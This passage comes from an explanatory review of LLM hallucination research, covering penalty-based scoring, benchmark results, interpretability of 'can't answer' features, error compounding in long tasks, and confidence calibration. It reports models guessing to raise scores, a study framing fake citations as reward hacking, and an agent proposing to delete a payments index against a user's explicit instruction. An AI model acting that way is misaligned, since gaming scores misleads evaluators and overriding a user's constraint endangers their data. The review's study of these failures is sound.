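which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 by mistake, and the *Nature* version has the right value.) A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

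Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have already used penalties of this kind. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do so in established tests rather than separate hallucination tests.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. In several of the other nine, a language model checks the answers and may accept a wrong one.

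SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones. The test counts unattempted questions separately, but developers often report only accuracy. In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini. The last two columns below show the scores after penalties are applied to the published percentages.

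| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini guesses too often under either penalty, because it is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts, and both models would score lower than one that never answered.

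### What happens when the model knows the penalty

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring affects the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, for prompts that did not mention scoring.

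| Model | Right / wrong without check | Right / wrong with check | Score when told of penalty 1, without / with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the check still helped slightly, but the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

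Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. This suggests that models can withhold some bad guesses when the prompt states a penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) builds on the same idea with a method that encourages abstention without changing the model.

However, at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. The prompt had set out the right incentives, so wrong incentives in the test can't explain this. Either training had left a tendency to guess that the instruction only partly overcame, or the models could not identify which answers were likely to be wrong.

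### A familiar name can switch off "can't answer"

The theory treats a model as a probability distribution and does not describe its internal workings. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of those workings in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using "features", units that often correspond to a concept a person can name. They mapped how the features influence each other and tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

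Lindsey and colleagues tested a model with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the prompt was plain text to be continued, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. When the question is about Michael Jordan, other features that represent known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

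This mechanism may also explain a hallucination that occurred without any interference. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the study. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The model seems to have recognised his name, and this seems to have been enough to suppress "can't answer" although it did not know his papers.

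The evidence for this account comes from four names and one model from 2024. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from the successful cases.

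If the account is right, some confident errors occur because something suppresses the model's signal that it may be wrong, as the familiar name did in the Karpathy case. A model that guesses to get a better score has some such signal and answers anyway. Penalties for wrong answers would prevent the first kind of error only if training with them also changed which features suppress "can't answer".

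### From short facts to derivations

Most of these examples are questions with one-line answers. Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to longer answers by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. The general bound still applies, but a proof with one harmless slip counts the same as a proof with a false main claim.

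The result about singletons does not carry over to reasoning, because it applies only to facts that are random and independent of each other. In the catering estimate from the first section, the answer to 120 × 12 follows from rules of arithmetic that appear throughout the training data, so a model can get it right without having seen that product.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model has to continue them in the same way. It can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and its average error rate on the two is at least 50%. They give a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since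 the model receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably gets the answer right. A better model can therefore remove some reasoning errors, but no model can work out a birthday that nobody recorded. Other problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, have a definite answer that no feasible computation will find.

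The scoring argument applies to derivations more directly. Benchmarks such as MATH and Omni-MATH compare the final answer with a reference, so a model that reports being stuck gets zero. On Problem 5 of First Proof, an admitted gap and a false claim of completeness both led to rejection. But besides answering or abstaining, a model that is unsure about a proof could prove a special case or mark one step as doubtful. A scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" gives no credit for either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

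### Objections to the argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study, notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, inability to retrieve a fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. The study compares questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable questions. The model should be about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response differs between them. The study presents this comparison as an experimental complement to the theory, not a correction.

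The SimpleQA comparison does not separate the causes either. It shows that a model can score higher on accuracy by guessing, but not that accuracy-based tests caused o4-mini to guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini while those tests were still dominant, yet it abstained on half the SimpleQA questions. In the *Nature* experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of questions when the prompt did not mention scoring. Developers can evidently train models to abstain more if they accept a small loss of accuracy.

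*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models as another source of pressure besides benchmarks. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use them to score a language model's outputs during post-training. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. If so, changing the leaderboards would leave part of the problem in place.

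*Innovation* (2026) examines the framework behind an earlier version of the theory (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). In that framework, a fact is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce, and everything else is a hallucination, even a correct proof of a new theorem. The 2025 preprint avoids this by defining valid texts separately from the training data, so a true statement can be valid even if no training document contains it.

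### Tests that penalise wrong answers

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues quoted Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 as saying that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". This has since changed somewhat. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and abstaining is not penalised, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added the test to version 4.0 of its main index and removed three older ones, including MMLU-Pro. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the test under factuality. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also used a "net score"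 with a penalty of 1.

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its two scores imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 and the models gave the same answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero.

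Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. In April 2026, it gave GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy, 57%. Live in the Future, a website, reports an 86% hallucination rate for the same model. This rate applies to the remaining 43% of questions, so the model answered 37% of all questions wrongly, or gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. Live in the Future instead divides 86% by 57% to get 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one, which mistakenly treats the 86% as a share of all questions.

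The lowest hallucination rate was 17% in April, for Grok 4.20, and 4% by November, for Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy. A model can also get a low rate by abstaining often. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

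Right-or-wrong tests remain common. Artificial Analysis still lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam among its evaluations. Its adaptation of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, is more relevant to long answers. Judges check each document against its sources, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out a doubtful claim, although it presumably still gets nothing for declining the whole task.

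## Do mistakes multiply as an answer gets longer?

Experiments since 2025 have found flaws in a simple calculation that suggests very long answers should almost always contain an error. The calculation assumes that a single falsehood makes a long answer wrong, as in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, so every further step is another chance to fail.

### The simple model

Suppose an answer has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the whole. The chance that the answer is right is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, an answer of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. Setting $p^n$ equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the length at which a model still succeeds that often:

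$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Chance that a step is right | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this argument against language models in a March 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means writing one token at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula more optimistically. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete answers ten times as long.

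The formula assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely, that the model never corrects a mistake, and that a mistake is equally likely at every step. None of these assumptions holds in general, but the exceptions do not always make long answers worse.

### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, the user names a word and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so only new mistakes lower the score.

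The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy started near 100% and fell as the conversation went on, though a constant $p$ of about 95.5% would have produced the same result.

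To test whether accuracy fell only because the conversation was getting longer, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

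Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues connect this decline to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Zhang, Press and colleagues described how one false statement leads a model to make others.

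Reasoning did remove the effect. With "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all of their earlier answers were wrong or none were. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. It may also be because the software deletes the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, since the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason.

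However, earlier mistakes can still mislead reasoning models in other settings. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the prompt and found that they led reasoning models to make new errors. The effect was strongest in smaller open models and weaker in frontier models. In the Game of 24, where a player combines numbers to make 24, the new solutions were similar in structure to the failed ones. Labelling the failed attempts as incorrect did not remove the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, repeatedly revised its own answers, they got worse.

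The two results may differ because a model in the running-sum task can ignore its earlier answers, while a model revising a draft has the faulty reasoning in its input. A single long chain of thought is probably closer to revising a draft, since the earlier reasoning stays in the input until the model finishes.

Usually solving a problem gives a model only limited protection against wrong answers in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem, over 50 attempts, with and without wrong answers in the context. On a spatial reasoning test, the correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 after two of its own wrong answers. It was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problems it usually solved tended to remain the ones it solved.

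### What repair is worth

In the simple model, every mistake is final, but reasoning models sometimes backtrack to correct one. The 24 traces described in the first section can't show how often these attempts succeed, because all of them reached a correct final answer.

A model that corrects its mistakes can take many more steps before an error becomes likely, even if it misses some. If it fixes a share $r$ of its wrong steps, the chance that a step ends up right rises from $p$ to $1 - (1-p)(1-r)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, this chance is 0.999, and the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of getting them all right rises from 69 to 693.

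*Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers more direct evidence, from olympiad-style mathematics problems. Two models wrote chains of thought with a long additional text in the prompt. The researchers then appended "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue. Both became more accurate, and they improved more when the researchers first removed the additional text. With that text present, the models also began fewer checks of their own, and those checks were less effective. Models therefore seem worse at correcting their own mistakes in long contexts.

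Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple model, the last three figures correspond to step accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%, differences that would be hard to detect by testing single steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the stronger models made fewer errors at each step or corrected more of them. All these models date from 2025, so current ones can probably complete more additions.

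### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of $n$ discs between three pegs, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Performance dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, and giving the models the solution method hardly helped. The researchers took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion.

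In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as an author, Alex Lawsen replied that the same models could write a short program that prints the full solution, so they must have understood the method. Sinha and colleagues similarly note that the models in Apple's tests followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, and argue that the fault lay in carrying out the plan, not in reasoning. Lawsen also argued that the scoring counted Tower of Hanoi answers as failures when token limits had cut them short, and that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

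In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026; EPFL and Apple) returned to two of the puzzles. They gave the model the best strategy, prohibited tools, and had it make each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. This removes self-conditioning, since the model never sees its earlier moves. It also prevents the model from correcting earlier mistakes, because a wrong position becomes the starting point for the next call.

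In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 discs. Voting works well when errors are this rare. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the majority of five independent attempts is right 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error. That would be almost impossible if each step had a 99% chance of being right and nothing caught the mistakes.

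The other puzzle was Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces in a single row have to swap sides. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates at a low reasoning setting.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One attempt per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
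| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Length explains little of this. With voting, the model solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the shorter, 255-move one. Pushkin and Abbé found error rates near zero on most moves and above 50% on a few. The typical mistake on these hard moves was a miscount. GPT-5.2 added an extra piece to a long row of blue ones, and o4-mini dropped a piece from a long row of red ones, so the board came out one cell too long or too short.

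Voting can't fix a step where most attempts make the same mistake. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all agree, a majority vote of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. The hard moves also differed between models, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) first has the model attempt the next move several times independently. If the attempts disagree, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and another eight from the position before it, and the program tallies the answers these sequences give for the disputed move. On the hardest move of the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Working through earlier moves correctly can thus help a model with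 a later one, although mistakes in them can mislead it.

Because of its extra calls, LEAD used about five times as many tokens as voting on the 195-move puzzle and 21 times as many on the 323-move one. It also relies on disagreement between attempts to find the hard steps, so when the attempts all make the same mistake, a confident error in a single step, LEAD accepts it without further checks. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2's 17 attempts agreed on a wrong move so often that success would have been close to zero, and Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of attempts to 70.

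These results don't fit either side of the dispute very well. The same model went from never solving a puzzle to always solving it when the procedure around it changed, so its failure was not a general inability to reason. But the model also kept making the same mistakes, so they were not random slips that accumulate with length.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also shows that the kind of step matters. Qwen3 models of the sizes that failed at the running sum could keep a counter that they increased by one and wrote down at every step. Each step of the running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition.

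### What time horizons show about the failure rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers broader and more realistic work than puzzles, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It tests AI agents, meaning language models that work in a loop, using tools and seeing the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to an agent's success rate at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80% success. Both horizons refer to the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

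In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. This is the simple model with minutes in place of steps. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$. The 80% horizon should then be $\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon.

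Claude Opus 4.5 was far from this prediction. Its 50% horizon on the original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Other models came closer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to the same suite that imply ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5.

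In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis found that the failure rate fell over time for every model. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall. The parameter was typically about 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15. If this reading is right, an agent that survives the start of a task becomes less likely to fail with each further minute, which is the opposite of mistakes multiplying.

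But a falling failure rate can also arise when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The overall failure rate seems to decline only because the difficult tasks account for most of the early failures. METR's data contain such differences. Among tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

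Zhao proves that the usual fitted curve can't settle the matter. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, a constant and a rising failure rate within each task could all produce the same curve. Repeated runs of one task contain more information. Let a task's chance of success be

$$P(t) = e^{-Z(t/c)^k}$$

where $Z$ is its difficulty, $c$ sets the time scale, and $k$ is below 1 for a falling failure rate, 1 for a constant one and above 1 for a rising one. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is $P(t)^2$. Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. At a constant rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is therefore as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. For the strongest models on the original suite, the median estimate of $1/k$ was 0.39, which gives 79 minutes instead of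 two hours and points to a rising rate.

None of Zhao's main analyses clearly showed a falling rate for any model. The evidence for a rising rate is less secure. The rise appeared in the five strongest models on the original suite, but on the newer suite it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people. The method also assumes that difficulty is distributed in the same way at every length, which the data can't confirm. And a rising rate could mean either that errors compound or that longer tasks get harder faster for agents than for people. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations. The running-sum experiment did this, and the models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the task went on.

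This uncertainty matters most for people who need high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

### Where long agent tasks break

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary sub-tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models worked on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As tasks grew longer, the success rate usually fell slowly at first and then sharply. Under the simple model, each added step would reduce success by the same proportion, so a sudden drop suggests that the later additions were riskier or brought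 many steps at once. The drop came earlier for website tasks than for operating system and database tasks.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of the failures to how the run unfolded, which includes bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated errors from earlier steps. The other 27.5% come from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. These labels involve a good deal of judgement. On 40 failed runs, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84.

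In one of their database examples, an early mistake spreads, as in the catering estimate in the first section. An agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table and produces inflated results. The failure in another example does not depend on an earlier mistake. A user tells the agent never to touch the payments data, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on the payments tables, although the instruction is still in its context.

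Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in a separate collection of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They caution that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

A better harness, the software around a model, may help agents complete longer tasks, as a better model can. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the harness often limits an agent more than the model does. Chen, Wang and Qu consider it an open problem how much each contributes to an agent's ability to finish long tasks.

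## Does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

A reader who cannot check every step of a long answer might ask the model how sure it is. The model's stated confidence would help if it matched how often the model is right, or at least if it were usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on short questions, where a single answer is right or wrong.

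### Three ways to obtain a confidence

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability a model gives each option's letter as the next token. They can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true", a method known as P(True). Or they can ask the model for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "somewhat high", which they then convert into a number. Most users, and sometimes researchers, can only ask for a percentage or a phrase. Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3, and got probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o.

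Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarise the early findings in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). OpenAI's GPT-4 report then showed that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the percentages post-trained models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities. A year later, Xiong and colleagues found that the stated percentages were still too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

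### Calibration before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73% but made calibration worse for every method of obtaining confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models.

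| Source of the confidence | Base model | Post-trained model in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training itself caused most of the loss of calibration. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities by 0.13, and presenting the question as a chat raised it by another 0.03.

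The rows are not directly comparable. The token probabilities of the four options add up to 1, but for the other methods the researchers asked about each option separately, so a model could call all four likely. Since only one option in four is right, a model that gave 90% to every option would have an ECE of 0.65. The post-trained models seem to have come close to this, since their ECE for percentages averaged 0.61.

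In their multiple-choice tests, Michael and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of all the options at once. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in most cases, which matches Tian and colleagues' earlier finding. But these models reasoned before they answered, which inflates the token probabilities. Once the reasoning has named C as the answer, the token "C" is very likely to follow whether or not C is right.

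### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are more confident in an answer because they gave it. They placed the same answer to the same question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model.

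The researchers inserted all the answers themselves, including the wrong ones, so the effect comes from the answer's place in the conversation. They suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is in it. This lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. However, three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have improved the ECE. The improvement doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

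Evidence for an ownership effect is mixed when models judge real work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro estimate the probability that software patches for 25 tasks were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. The patches differed in quality, whereas the MMLU experiment used identical answers.

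### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues found an average overconfidence of 9 points across 11 models, but the results differed greatly between tests. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the exam for US law schools, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 45% of the time with an average confidence of 71%. In another test, models were shown answers from a dataset, told that these were their own earlier answers, and asked how likely each was to be right. About 52% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, and o3's was 54%.

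These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability for any guess. With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, averaging 81% when the true probability was 92%.

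People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, it will be too high on hard questions and may be too low on easy ones, even without a motive such as vanity. Severe overconfidence is therefore likely in research-level mathematics, as in First Proof, although nobody asked the systems in those tests to state their confidence as a percentage.

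Reasoning models matched their stated confidence to difficulty much better than the other models did. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. These figures appear to come from LifeEval alone, because it is the only test in the study where the true probability of each answer is known. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training. A language model that judged the responses found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of responses from o3.

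Memory is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the judge found such evidence in less than 1% of the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These two models had an ECE of 0.04 and 0.06 on LifeEval, compared with an average of 0.15 for the non-reasoning models. But both models were badly overconfident on the LSAT puzzles, so good calibration on one kind of question does not guarantee it on another.

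### Does more reasoning improve confidence?

Two studies seem to contradict each other. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, concluded that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident.

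Yoon and colleagues had models answer a question and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". On the factual questions in TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.13, and a reasoning model built from it had an ECE of 0.04. Their AUROCs, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, were much closer, at 0.77 and 0.78. The better calibration doesn't depend on giving more right answers. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%), but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

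The researchers also interrupted the chain of thought at eleven points and each time asked the model for an answer and its confidence. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the chain went on, while the other models showed no such trend. But adding "Wait" at the end of the chain to force further reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

Lacombe and colleagues gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked them to guess whether scientists had labelled their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average guess was 6% above the scientists' average without thinking and 21% above it with a budget of 384 thinking tokens. Accuracy rose from 42% to 45% with a small budget, fell to 36% at 768 tokens, and returned to 42% with the largest budget of 24,576.

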